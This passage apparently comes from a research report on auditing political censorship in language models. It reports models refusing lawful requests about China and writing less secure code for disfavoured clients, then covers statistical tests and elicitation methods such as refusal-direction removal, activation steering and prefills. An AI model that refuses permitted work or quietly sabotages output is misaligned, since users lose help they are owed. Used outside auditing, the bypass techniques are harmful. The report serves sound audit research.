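In one prompt from Liu and colleagues, an ordinary citizen asks for help organising a peaceful, lawful strike in Guangzhou and Wuhan against the Chinese government's new minimum-wage policy. Another prompt changes only the cities, to Lyon and Marseille, and the government, to France's. If a model refuses the first request and helps with the second, general caution is a poor explanation, because a model wary of strikes would refuse both. Language skill and model size don't explain the difference either, since the same model received both prompts in the same language.

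Changing only the country name does not rule out every other explanation for a different answer, because the relevant facts change too. Organising a strike is routine in Lyon but can lead to arrest in Guangzhou, so a model might refuse the Guangzhou request for the user's safety.

### The same request in three places

In an experiment published in September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested four Chinese models, four American ones and two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 216 political prompts cover 18 policies, and each prompt has three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place such as "Riverton and Oakvale". The fictional version shows whether naming any city makes a difference.

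Two AI reviewers classified the responses. They counted redirecting the user to official channels as a refusal, so the figures include some responses that are evasions in the sense used here. On a sample of 480 responses, their labels agreed closely with human ones (a kappa of 0.94). These are the refusal rates for English prompts:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
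| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Changing the request's setting from a foreign democracy to China raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 points. The models treated foreign and fictional places almost alike, so the effect is specific to China.

The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, by 23 points. Concern for the user's safety could explain this gap and part of the Chinese models' gap. If real danger raises refusal rates equally in both groups, subtracting one gap from the other leaves about 39 points that are particular to the Chinese models.

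The results for individual models suggest that danger to the user is not the main reason. Of the 72 requests about China, 18 asked only for help writing something in support of a government policy, which carries little risk. DeepSeek refused all but seven of the 72, so it refused at least 11 of these 18. By the same reasoning, ByteDance's Doubao refused at least 17.

### Organising people or stating an opinion

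Research on Chinese social media has found that censors often tolerate criticism of the government but remove posts that could bring people together for collective action. To test whether models follow the same pattern, Liu and colleagues varied two more details. Half the prompts ask for help organising other people, for example in a strike, petition or boycott, and half ask for help with research or writing that the user will do alone. Half support the government's policy and half oppose it. The Chinese models refused these shares, averaged over the three places:

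| Request | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organising others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

Organising raised refusals by 27 points on average, while opposing the government raised them by 15. In the most informative cell, the models refused 53.7% of requests that were peaceful, lawful and favourable to the government, which a rule against criticism would not produce.

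The American models also refused more organising requests, but the increase depended more on the user's political side than it did for the Chinese models. Organising raised the American models' refusals by 22 points when the user opposed the government and by 7 when the user supported it. For the Chinese models, the increases were 24 and 30 points.

This comparison is less clean than the one between places because a request to organise a strike differs from a request to write a brief in more than one detail. As a check, the team wrote 12 non-political prompts about activities such as a charity book drive. The Chinese models refused the organising versions 8 percentage points more often, a difference of two responses out of 24. That is too little data to measure a general reluctance to organise events, but such a reluctance looks unlikely to explain the whole 27-point gap.

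The average also hides large differences between the four Chinese models:

| Model | Refusals, China | Refusals, foreign democracy | Effect of organising, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% | +49 |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% | −2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% | +19 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% | +42 |

DeepSeek and Doubao both refused nearly every political request about China, whether or not it involved organising, so organising could hardly raise Doubao's refusal rate there. The 49-point effect of organising on Doubao's refusals must come almost entirely from requests about foreign and fictional places. The theory that the models have absorbed the Chinese state's fear of collective action at home predicts the largest effect for China, so it fits this result poorly. A simpler description is that Doubao avoids Chinese politics altogether and avoids helping people organise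 political action anywhere.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the models refuse criticism because they mistake it for organising. They gave the Chinese models the same prompts in Chinese and asked only whether each prompt involved organising people. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi labelled the solo writing tasks correctly 95% of the time, so confusion is not a good explanation for their refusals. Doubao refused to classify 61 of the 72 organising requests about China that it was shown.

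### What an overall refusal rate hides

The same study includes 58 requests for help with abuses of power, such as manipulating an election or planning a coup. Qwen3.8 Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each refused 87.9% of them. In the place experiment, however, Qwen refused 71% of lawful requests about China and 12.5% of otherwise identical ones about foreign democracies. An auditor with only the 87.9% figure would miss this difference and conclude that the two models are equally restrictive.

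Matched pairs can still understate a restriction if the auditor counts only refusals. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising had about the same effect as in English, but the gap between China and foreign democracies was about 18 points, down from 62 in English. Heavily qualified answers that gave only part of the requested help made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. These answers were concentrated on requests about China, and counting them as failures widens the gap to 32 points. The coding of the Chinese responses is preliminary.

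The experiment also cannot separate the effects of the models' weights from those of the services running them, partly because the team counted blocks by the providers' content filters as refusals. The two small open-weight models had an average gap of about 15 points, but that average combines a Chinese model with an American one. The English prompts are public, so an auditor can run them on any downloaded model.

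### Tiananmen Square and Kent State

Swapping place names works for requests about strikes and petitions, but a question about a historical event has to be compared with one about a different event. Frank therefore gave each of the 32 English prompts on sensitive Chinese topics a structurally similar counterpart. Frank paired Tiananmen Square with Kent State University, where Ohio National Guard soldiers killed four students in 1970, and Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent during the Second World War. Tibet's counterpart is Western Sahara, a territory mostly under Moroccan control.

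The wordings range from neutral to provocative, which helps to separate topic from tone. A model that refuses even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" is restricting the topic. If it answers that question but refuses a prompt that calls Xi Jinping a dictator, it may be reacting to the tone. Refusing the counterpart, an equally provocative prompt about an American subject, also points to tone, while answering it points to a political restriction that only harsh wording triggers.

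Frank reports that Chinese models refuse at every intensity of wording, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refuses only harsh wording. The distinction is useful, but the evidence for Phi-4-mini is thin. It refused none of the English prompts, and the Chinese set has only the two harshest wordings, so these data can't show whether it would also refuse a neutral question in Chinese.

Frank also ran the 32 pairs on 46 models through an online intermediary and got usable results for 38. Of these, 29 treated the Chinese and comparison prompts within 10 points of each other. Four treated the Chinese prompts more than 20 points worse: Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3-8B (74 points each), Amazon's Nova (38) and a model from the Chinese company Meituan (21). Refusals by the downloadable Qwen3-8B can't fully explain its 74-point gap, because it refused only 4 of the 32 English prompts in Frank's own tests. The 46-model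 run may have counted more than refusals, or the hosted copy may have behaved differently.

An earlier screen with only eight pairs gave very different results. Kimi K2's gap was 88 points with eight pairs and 9 with 32, while ERNIE's went from −50 to +74. Frank attributes the early results to noise, because one prompt out of eight moves the rate by 12.5 points. Noise alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. An 88-point gap means a difference on seven of eight pairs, which would almost never happen by chance if the real gap were 9 points. Something else probably changed too, such as the choice of prompts, the scoring or the number of service errors.

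### Are the historical parallels equivalent?

Frank checked the pairs by giving all 64 prompts to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash, which answered every one neutrally. This shows that the questions can be answered, but it doesn't show whether the events in each pair are comparable.

Four people died at Kent State, while estimates for the Tiananmen Square crackdown in Beijing run from hundreds to thousands. An American presidential commission investigated the Kent State shootings, but the Chinese government has never published a full account of 1989. The United States formally apologised in 1988 for interning Japanese Americans, whereas China denies abuses in Xinjiang. A model could therefore answer more cautiously about the Chinese events because they are deadlier, more recent or still in dispute, which would exaggerate the measured restriction. Comparing Tibet with Western Sahara could instead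 hide a restriction on Tibet, because Western Sahara is much less famous and a model may answer poorly about it for lack of information.

CTGT's pairing of the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor is a closer match, because both were famines under communist governments that killed millions. No single parallel will match on everything, so an auditor can use several for each topic and check whether the gap persists, or give the same pairs to reference models and subtract their gap, as with the 23 points above. Fictional events won't work, because a question about an invented massacre has no correct answer.

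The scoring must also suit both prompts in a pair. Frank reports that every model scored about 1, or neutral, on the comparison prompts. But the steering scale measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, so an answer that repeated an official American account of Kent State could also score 1. The scores therefore show that the party line appears only on Chinese subjects, not that the models are neutral about American history.

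### Code written for different clients

A restriction could also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested this by adding a short description of the client to otherwise identical programming requests. The security company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 weights itself, so DeepSeek's service could not have affected the results. It combined 50 coding tasks with 121 client settings and ran each combination five times. A judge model scored the security of the code. On a sample of 85 responses, its verdicts on whether the code was vulnerable agreed with a human's 91% of the time.

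CrowdStrike found that 19% of the code was vulnerable without a client description, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. The comparison also changes both the type of system and the region. The right baseline is an industrial control system with no region given, which CrowdStrike tested but did not use here.

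In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other clients in Tibet. The concern is justified because, even if no description had any effect, the highest of 120 rates would typically reach about 25% by chance, assuming the 250 responses in each setting were independent. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong each made the code significantly less secure, but nobody can judge how large those effects were without the individual rates.

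gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes a failed attempt to reproduce the result. It says little either way. The judge model in that attempt rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without trigger words, which left little room for an increase, and the team had no security background.

The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 declined 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always helped. R1 often wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then ended with a one-sentence apology. No serving filter was involved, so that behaviour must come from the weights. The refusals also complicate the security figures, which for Falun Gong cover only the requests R1 accepted.

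Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, published on 21 October 2026, has a better outcome measure because Hirundo ran real attacks on the finished applications. The 11-point gap described earlier is between applications for an American and a Chinese defence contractor, a fairly well-matched pair because only the country differs. Hirundo also tested applications for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, nearly half of them let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client, but that pair differs in both place and kind of organisation. When the prompts included security instructions, 74% of the American contractor's applications were exploitable, compared with 59% of the neutral client's.

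These results all come from one model and one task. Hirundo picked the task with the clearest gap, so the gap is likely to shrink when someone repeats the test, even if it is real.

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* covers four Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with 130%, 20% and 5% more vulnerabilities when the client was an American federal agency than when no client was named. The natural comparison is with a government agency in another country. The design included a Chinese one, but the headline figures don't use it. Some of the longer client descriptions also differ in several details at once. The American one mentions classified systems and strict security standards, while the neutral one mentions neither. Because of refusals, only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs received a vulnerability score, an average of fewer than eight for each combination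 of model and client.

Booz Allen also wrote requests about China and matching requests about Russia, such as requests for tools to detect hackers working for each state. It says the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russian one in all cases. However, its own chart of China-related tasks shows no model with a refusal rate above 80%. The published list of 20 prompts also contains only nine pairs. The other two prompts, for a whistleblower application and an application for the Uyghur diaspora, have no Russian version.

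All three companies stand to benefit from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security products, Hirundo sells a service that repairs models and has published a modified Qwen3-Coder, and Booz Allen advises the American government on technology.

None of the tests shows that anyone intended the models to write unsafe code. A matched pair can show that the client's name changes the output, but a deliberate instruction and an accidental association would produce the same gap. CrowdStrike considers deliberate training unlikely. It suggests that political training taught R1 to associate names like Falun Gong with something bad, which made its work for such clients worse in general. Earlier CrowdStrike figures fit this explanation. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports that code was insecure or faulty in about 23% of standard responses, but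 in more than 42% when the client was the terrorist group Islamic State. Disapproval of the client would explain that difference better than Chinese politics would.

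## Which statistical tests separate an omission from chance?

Models answer differently from run to run, and any list of prompts is only a sample of what people might ask. A gap between sensitive prompts and their matches can therefore appear even when the model has no restriction. A significance test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the sensitive detail made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

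### A paired test, worked through

Suppose an auditor gives a model 32 matched pairs of prompts, and it refuses 14 of the sensitive prompts and 2 of their matches. It refuses both prompts in 2 pairs, neither in 18, only the sensitive one in 12, and only the match in none.

Only the 12 differing pairs carry information about the sensitive detail. If that detail made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability that all 12 go the same way is

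2 × (1/2)¹² = 2/4,096 ≈ 0.0005.

The factor of 2 covers the opposite outcome, in which the model refuses only the matches. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. A test that ignored the pairing and compared 14 of 32 with 2 of 32 would give a p-value of about 0.001.

If three pairs differ, all in the same direction, p is 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least six differing pairs, all in the same direction, so an audit of 32 pairs can easily miss a mild restriction. If the sensitive detail triggers a refusal in one pair out of ten, and no pair differs in the other direction, an audit of 32 pairs would reach significance about 9% of the time, and an audit of 100 pairs about 94% of the time.

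A p-value doesn't give the size of the effect, so the auditor should also report a confidence interval for each refusal rate. The usual formula assumes a normal distribution, so it works badly for small samples. For 2 refusals out of 32, it gives a 95% interval from −2% to 15%, although a refusal rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions. The Wilson interval is 2% to 20% for the matches and 28% to 61% for the sensitive prompts.

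### Subtracting the reference models' gap

The sensitive subjects may also be ones that most models treat cautiously. Suppose the auditor runs several reference models and takes their majority response to each prompt. They refuse 3 sensitive prompts and 2 matches, and only one pair differs. Their gap is 1/32, or 3.1 points, compared with 12/32, or 37.5 points, for the audited model. The *difference in differences* is

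37.5 − 3.1 = 34.4 points.

To test whether general caution explains the gap, the auditor subtracts the reference result from the model's result for each pair. If the one pair on which the reference models differ is among the 12 pairs on which the model differs, 11 pairs still differ in the same direction and p is about 0.001. If it is another pair, 12 differ in one direction and one in the other, and p is about 0.003. General caution is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, provided these reference models are a fair standard.

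### Thirty-two prompts can be only eight topics

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but often they aren't. Frank's 32 English prompts, for example, cover eight topics in four wordings each, and a model that refuses one wording is likely to refuse the others.

Suppose the invented audit has the same structure, and the 12 differing pairs are all four wordings of three topics. The auditor then has three topics with a gap, not 12 independent cases, and p is 0.25. If the 12 pairs are spread over all eight topics, p is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. The overall gap is 37.5 percentage points either way, but only the second pattern is good evidence that the restriction extends to other sensitive topics.

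*Clustered* standard errors account for such groups, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for them, including for paired data. In the version with three topics, clustering raises the standard error of the gap from 8.7 to 18.3 points. Corrections of this size are common. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, clustered errors can be more than three times the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

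Clustered intervals can still be unreliable when there are few groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals that assume a normal distribution were too narrow in small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the groups was reliable across sample sizes.

Asking the same prompt repeatedly creates a more extreme version of the problem. If the auditor ran each prompt ten times and the model always gave the same result, there would be 120 differing pairs of responses. The coin-toss formula would give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁶, although the auditor would have learned nothing about any new topic. The correct procedure is to average the ten responses to each prompt first. The variance of the overall average is then roughly

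*B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*),

where *n* is the number of independent prompts, *k* the number of responses to each, *B* the variance between prompts and *W* the variance between responses to the same prompt. More responses reduce only the second term.

Averaging several responses to each question can help when responses vary a lot. For a coding test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that the standard error of a paired comparison is about 4 points, or 1 to 2 points after averaging. Averaging doesn't reduce the standard error when a model refuses the same prompts every time.

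A narrower test compares many responses to one prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) samples GPT-4's and other models' responses to a fixed prompt and tests whether the two sets differ. A significant result applies only to that prompt, so a claim about a topic needs several different prompts.

Testing more items doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of prompt wording, judge model and sampling temperature, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026). Repeating the analysis with a second judge and different wording shows how much the result depends on those choices. The auditor also needs to correct for judge errors before running any of these tests.

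### Testing whether a model stands out from its peers

Matched pairs require a close parallel for every prompt. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) avoid this requirement in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* by giving several models the same questions. They use two scores to test whether one model, the target, stands out from the rest.

The first score compares the answers' embeddings. For question *i*, it is the average distance between the target's answer and the answers of the other *K* − 1 models:

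*δᵢ* = (sum of the cosine distances to the other answers) / (*K* − 1).

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so answers with similar meanings are close to 0. The target's overall score, *D*, is the average of *δᵢ* over all *N* questions. The researchers calculate the same score for the other models, leaving out the target, and compare the two averages with Welch's t-test:

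*t* = (*D*_target − *D*_others) / √(*s*²_target/*N* + *s*²_others/*N*).

Here *s*² is the variance of each group's scores across questions, and *t* is the difference measured in standard errors. Welch's test allows the two variances to differ.

The second score uses a judge model, which rates each answer from neutral to fully censored. For each question, the researchers subtract the median rating of the other models from the target's rating:

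*dᵢ* = target's rating − median rating of the others.

The target's score is the median of *dᵢ* over all questions. Scores are medians because the steps on such a scale may not be equally large. The p-value comes from a *bootstrap*, which draws *N* questions at random from the original *N*, allowing repeats, and recalculates the scores. After 20,000 draws, p is approximately the share in which the target's score is no higher than that of the other models.

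The experiment used eight models or services, with GPT-4o writing the questions and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judges. The last column shows how far the target's median score exceeded that of the others on the ten-point scale:

| Questions | Target | Embedding distance, target and others | p, Welch's test | Excess rating from the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on China | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.056 and 0.023 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 and 7 |
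| 100 on the United States | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.030 and 0.028 | 0.08 | 0 and 0 |
| 50 on Meta | Meta AI chatbot | 0.052 and 0.027 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 and 2.5 |

Three other embedding models and three other rating scales led to the same conclusions. As in *Relative Bias*, the versions run outside the developers' own services did not stand out. On China, R1 on AWS had an average distance of 0.029, compared with 0.032 for the others. On Meta, the open-weight Llama 4 scored 0.030, compared with 0.034.

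To check that the scores respond to a real restriction, Arbabi and Kerschbaum trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B on answers from R1 on DeepSeek's service and from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with R1 supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. Both scores rose with R1's share, and one pass through the training data was enough to produce a detectable difference. This is good evidence that the scores are sensitive, but weaker evidence about false alarms, because no version was trained only on Claude's answers.

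The researchers checked for false alarms by treating each of the eight models as the target in turn. On China and Meta, the embedding test flagged only the expected model. But on American politics, it flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.00000004) and Meta's chatbot (p = 0.0002), although neither judge rated their answers as unusually restricted. The test was probably picking up a difference in style. A tiny p-value can therefore occur even when a model omits nothing, and the researchers recommend the embedding test only as a first screen.

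The judge score has the opposite weakness. It is a median over questions, so it stays at zero unless the target stands out on about half of them. In the invented audit, the model refused 14 of 32 sensitive prompts. If a judge rated those refusals 10 and every other answer 1, the median excess would be 0 and the bootstrap p-value about 0.7. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.0005 for the same 14 refusals. A model that refused every question in four of ten categories and answered the rest normally would also pass the judge-score test.

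### How much depends on the other models?

A restriction that comparison models share with the target affects the two scores differently. With seven comparison models, the median rating is the fourth highest, so three of them could share the restriction without affecting the result much, but if four did, the target would look normal. The embedding score weakens more gradually, since each model that gives the same restricted answers lowers the target's average distance by about a seventh.

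Arbabi and Kerschbaum recommend choosing comparison models from different developers, and note that including Chinese models might change their result on China. Their method of rotating which model is the target can expose a single unusual model, but not a slant they all share.

They also assume that the models are independent of each other and that the questions are too. The eight models include two copies of R1 and two versions of Llama 4, so there are only six families. GPT-4o wrote all the questions, in categories of ten, and answers within a category are probably similar.

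In a rough worst case, ten questions in a category would provide no more information than one, and the standard errors would be √10, or about 3.2, times larger. For China, *t* would fall from 14.9 to 4.7, but with ten categories *p* would still be only about 0.0006, so the result is secure. For Meta, *t* would fall from 7.3 to 2.3, and with five categories *p* would rise from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.04, so the result could be much weaker than it appears.

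Welch's test also doesn't account for all the models having answered the same questions. A paired test would usually be more sensitive, so the p-value of 0.08 for R1 on American politics might fall below 0.05. The judges' ratings are better evidence that R1 is not restricted on that topic.

### What happened when a screen grew from 8 prompts to 32

With eight pairs of prompts, 14 models in Frank's 46-model screen appeared to treat Chinese subjects much worse than the comparison subjects, and another eight appeared to do the reverse. With 32 pairs, only four models had gaps above 20 points, and the reverse pattern disappeared. Kimi K2's gap fell from 88 points to 9, one DeepSeek V3 version's from 75 to −3, and MiniMax's from 61 to 0.

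A significance test would not have prevented the mistake about Kimi K2. Seven of the eight pairs differed, all in the same direction, which gave a p-value of 0.016. The later gap of 9 points corresponds to about three of 32 pairs, for which p is at least 0.25. A p-value does not show whether the prompts were unrepresentative or the set-up had changed.

One safeguard is to run the whole procedure on two sets of responses from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. Any gap between the two sets would come from noise or a fault in the procedure. Adding new topics helps more than rewording prompts. Frank's larger screen tests the effect of tone fairly well with 32 prompts, but they cover only eight topics.

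### Testing many topics

An auditor who tests 20 unrestricted topics at the 0.05 level should expect one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The same problem arises when a company tries many tasks and publishes the one with the clearest gap. With 11 tasks, as in Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 43%.

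The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. For 20 topics, only p-values up to 0.0025 count. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the topics the auditor reports. It works as follows:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the *i*-th p-value with 0.05 × *i*/*m*.
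3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and report that topic and all those before it.

Suppose the five smallest p-values for 20 topics are 0.0005, 0.004, 0.007, 0.03 and 0.04. Their thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. The auditor reports the first three topics and treats the other two as leads for further testing. A Bonferroni correction would keep only the first.

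Each topic also needs enough prompts to make a small p-value possible. With four pairs per topic, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so no topic could reach significance even without a correction. With ten pairs, it is about 0.002. If a crawler or an earlier screen suggested the topics, the auditor should test them on new prompts, because the original prompts were used to select the topics and will tend to exaggerate the gap.

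### Four models against four

Claims about a group, such as Chinese models in general, require a sample of models as well as prompts. Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models are especially restrictive on politics, using 58 harmful political requests and 58 non-political ones of similar severity:

| Models | Refused, political | Refused, non-political | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
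| Four Chinese models | 88.8% | 100.0% | −11.2 |
| Four American models | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 |

The difference in differences is 18.4 points. Treating the roughly 930 responses as independent would give a p-value below 0.00001, but the comparison involves only eight models.

The researchers therefore used a randomisation test. If a model's origin made no difference, the labels "Chinese" and "American" would be arbitrary. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight models as Chinese, and the test recalculates the difference between the groups for each. The reported p-value is 0.243, or 17 of the 70 assignments, which seems to count differences at least as large as the observed one in either direction. The published rates for each model give about 9 such assignments in the predicted direction, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.13. Neither p-value is statistically significant.

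The result also depends heavily on two American models. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused only 20.7% of the political requests and GPT-4o refused 60.3%. Without them, the difference is −0.9 points.

Comparing four models with four others can't produce a one-sided p-value below 1/70 (0.014), however large the difference is. The minimum is 1/20 for three against three and 1/8 for one against seven. So comparing R1 with seven other models can show that R1 is unusual on a set of questions, but it can't establish a rule about Chinese models.

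Liu and colleagues' study of organising requests has the same limit. Asking for help organising people raised the Chinese models' refusals by 18.8 points more for political activities than for non-political ones. The p-value is 0.037 when responses are grouped by topic but 0.26 when they are grouped by model. The effect probably extends to other topics for these four models, but the evidence that it extends to other Chinese models is weak.

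### What a null result still allows

A model that refuses none of 32 prompts may still have a restriction. If its true refusal rate is *r* and the prompts are independent, the chance of no refusals is (1 − *r*)³². Setting this to 0.05 gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.089.

GLM-Z1 refused none of Frank's 32 English prompts, but refusal rates up to nearly 9% on similar prompts remain plausible. The usual normal formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty. If refusals depend mainly on the topic, the effective sample is only eight topics, and the model could refuse up to 31% of such topics. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need 299 independent prompts with no refusals.

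A gap that is not statistically significant doesn't show equal treatment. To test for equal treatment, the auditor can use an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the gap lies inside a margin set in advance. Liu and colleagues used a margin of 10 points to compare the Chinese models' refusals for foreign and fictional places. The difference was 4.5 points with a standard error of 2.0, clearly inside the margin (p = 0.004). They call the two settings statistically indistinguishable, although in their own regression the difference is significantly greater than zero. Together, the two tests suggest a real difference of less than 10 points.

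Frank calls 29 models neutral because their measured gaps were within 10 points, which is a weaker standard than establishing that the true gaps are. For example, if three pairs differ in each direction, the measured gap is zero but its standard error is about 8 points. The 90% interval, which corresponds to an equivalence test at the 0.05 level, runs from about −13 to 13 points. If pairs differed at the same rate and the measured gap were still zero, the auditor would need at least 51 independent pairs to establish that the true gap is within 10 points.

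## Does the model know what it leaves out?

A reliable gap between a model's answers on a sensitive topic and on its comparison topic can come from suppressed or absent knowledge. A different prompt or a little further training may bring out suppressed facts. Absent facts have to come from more training text or from documents supplied with the question.

Mistaking a lack of knowledge for a refusal to share it can make a model worse. Suppose a company retrains a model to stop refusing questions about Tibet, but the model never learned much about Tibet. The retrained model will invent answers, and an audit that counts refusals will record an improvement.

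### What one correct answer is worth

Suppose a fact is so specific that a model that doesn't know it would guess it in 1 of 1,000 responses, while a model that knows it but usually suppresses it would state it in 1 of 20. Over ten responses, the model that knows the fact has a 40% chance of stating it at least once, and the guessing model has a 1% chance. At least one correct answer in ten responses is about 40 times as likely if the model knows the fact.

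Ten failures are much less informative. The model that knows the fact fails all ten times in 60% of cases, compared with 99% for the guessing model. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help if that prompt suppresses the fact completely.

The argument is weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If a model assigns equal probability to ten years for Li Hongzhi's departure from China, it has a 65% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten tries. The auditor should look for details that are hard to guess, or require the model to give the right answer more often than the wrong ones.

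### How many facts can an auditor recover?

Casademunt and colleagues tried several ways of getting two Qwen3 models to state the facts missing from their ordinary answers to the 90 questions on Chinese politics. In the table, a fact counts under "ten answers" if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, one answer | Qwen3-32B, ten answers | Qwen3-VL-8B, one answer | Qwen3-VL-8B, ten answers |
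|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 44.9% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 26.5% |
| System prompt asking for accuracy | 57.2% | 76.1% | 17.3% | 26.9% |
| Prefill that restates the question | 52.3% | 77.4% | 21.5% | 36.7% |
| Steering activations towards truthfulness | 61.8% | 84.9% | 23.0% | 39.5% |
| Version with its refusal direction removed | 61.2% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 42.5% |
| Plain text completion, without the chat format | 53.5% | 85.1% | 29.2% | 60.9% |
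| 16 truthful answers to other questions first | 72.3% | 85.9% | 33.7% | 49.7% |
| Further training on honesty | 55.4% | 77.3% | 52.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (reference) | 82.0% | 97.8% | 82.0% | 97.8% |

No method was best for both models. Qwen3-32B already stated 69% of the facts over ten ordinary answers, and four methods raised this to about 85%. The smaller model improved most after further training, from 26.5% to 73.2%. The training examples showed an assistant truthfully telling a user whether its previous answer had been honest, and had nothing to do with Chinese politics.

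Several methods seem to work by weakening the suppression rather than by encouraging honesty. Putting random chat exchanges before the question also made Qwen3-32B noticeably more truthful. The benefit of truthful examples peaked at 16 examples and shrank at 32. Longer answers probably explain part of the gain from plain text completion, because they have room for more facts, but they don't explain why the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that contradicted a fact fell from 37% to 17%.

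The two most promising methods that need no access to activations also worked on much larger models:

| Model | Ordinary question, ten answers | Plain text completion | Truthful examples first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

The share of facts that appeared in none of DeepSeek's ten answers fell from 49% to 4% when truthful examples preceded the question. Most of DeepSeek's omissions on these questions are therefore suppressed knowledge.

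Even with truthful examples first, Qwen3-32B contradicted 8% of the facts more often than it stated them, and never mentioned another 6%. For the smaller model after honesty training, the figures were 20% and 7%. These facts may be absent from the models, or the models may suppress them more strongly. The fact list also contains errors and the judge model makes some, although GPT-4.1-mini missed only about 2% of the facts under the same scoring. One method may recover facts that another misses, so an auditor should combine the results of several methods.

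### Recalled, guessed or suggested?

A recovered statement is evidence that the model knew a fact only if the fact didn't come from somewhere else. The training examples are an unlikely source, because they didn't cover the sensitive topics. Casademunt and colleagues found that honesty examples written by Qwen models generally worked better than those written by Anthropic's Claude, so the models were not simply copying a Western model's knowledge.

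Further training could still change which account a model tends to give. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, made the Qwen models more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 did not. The researchers suggest that the original Alpaca answers may have passed on non-Chinese values. Those values would affect how readily the models repeat criticism of China, but would not supply the facts of what happened at a particular Hong Kong metro station.

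A question can also give away part of its answer. One of the 90 questions asks why an incident on the Hong Kong metro on 31 August 2019 became "a focal point for rumors and distrust". One reference fact is that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion, which a model could guess from the question. Another is that police used force at Prince Edward station. The question doesn't name the station, so a model that names it has probably recalled it.

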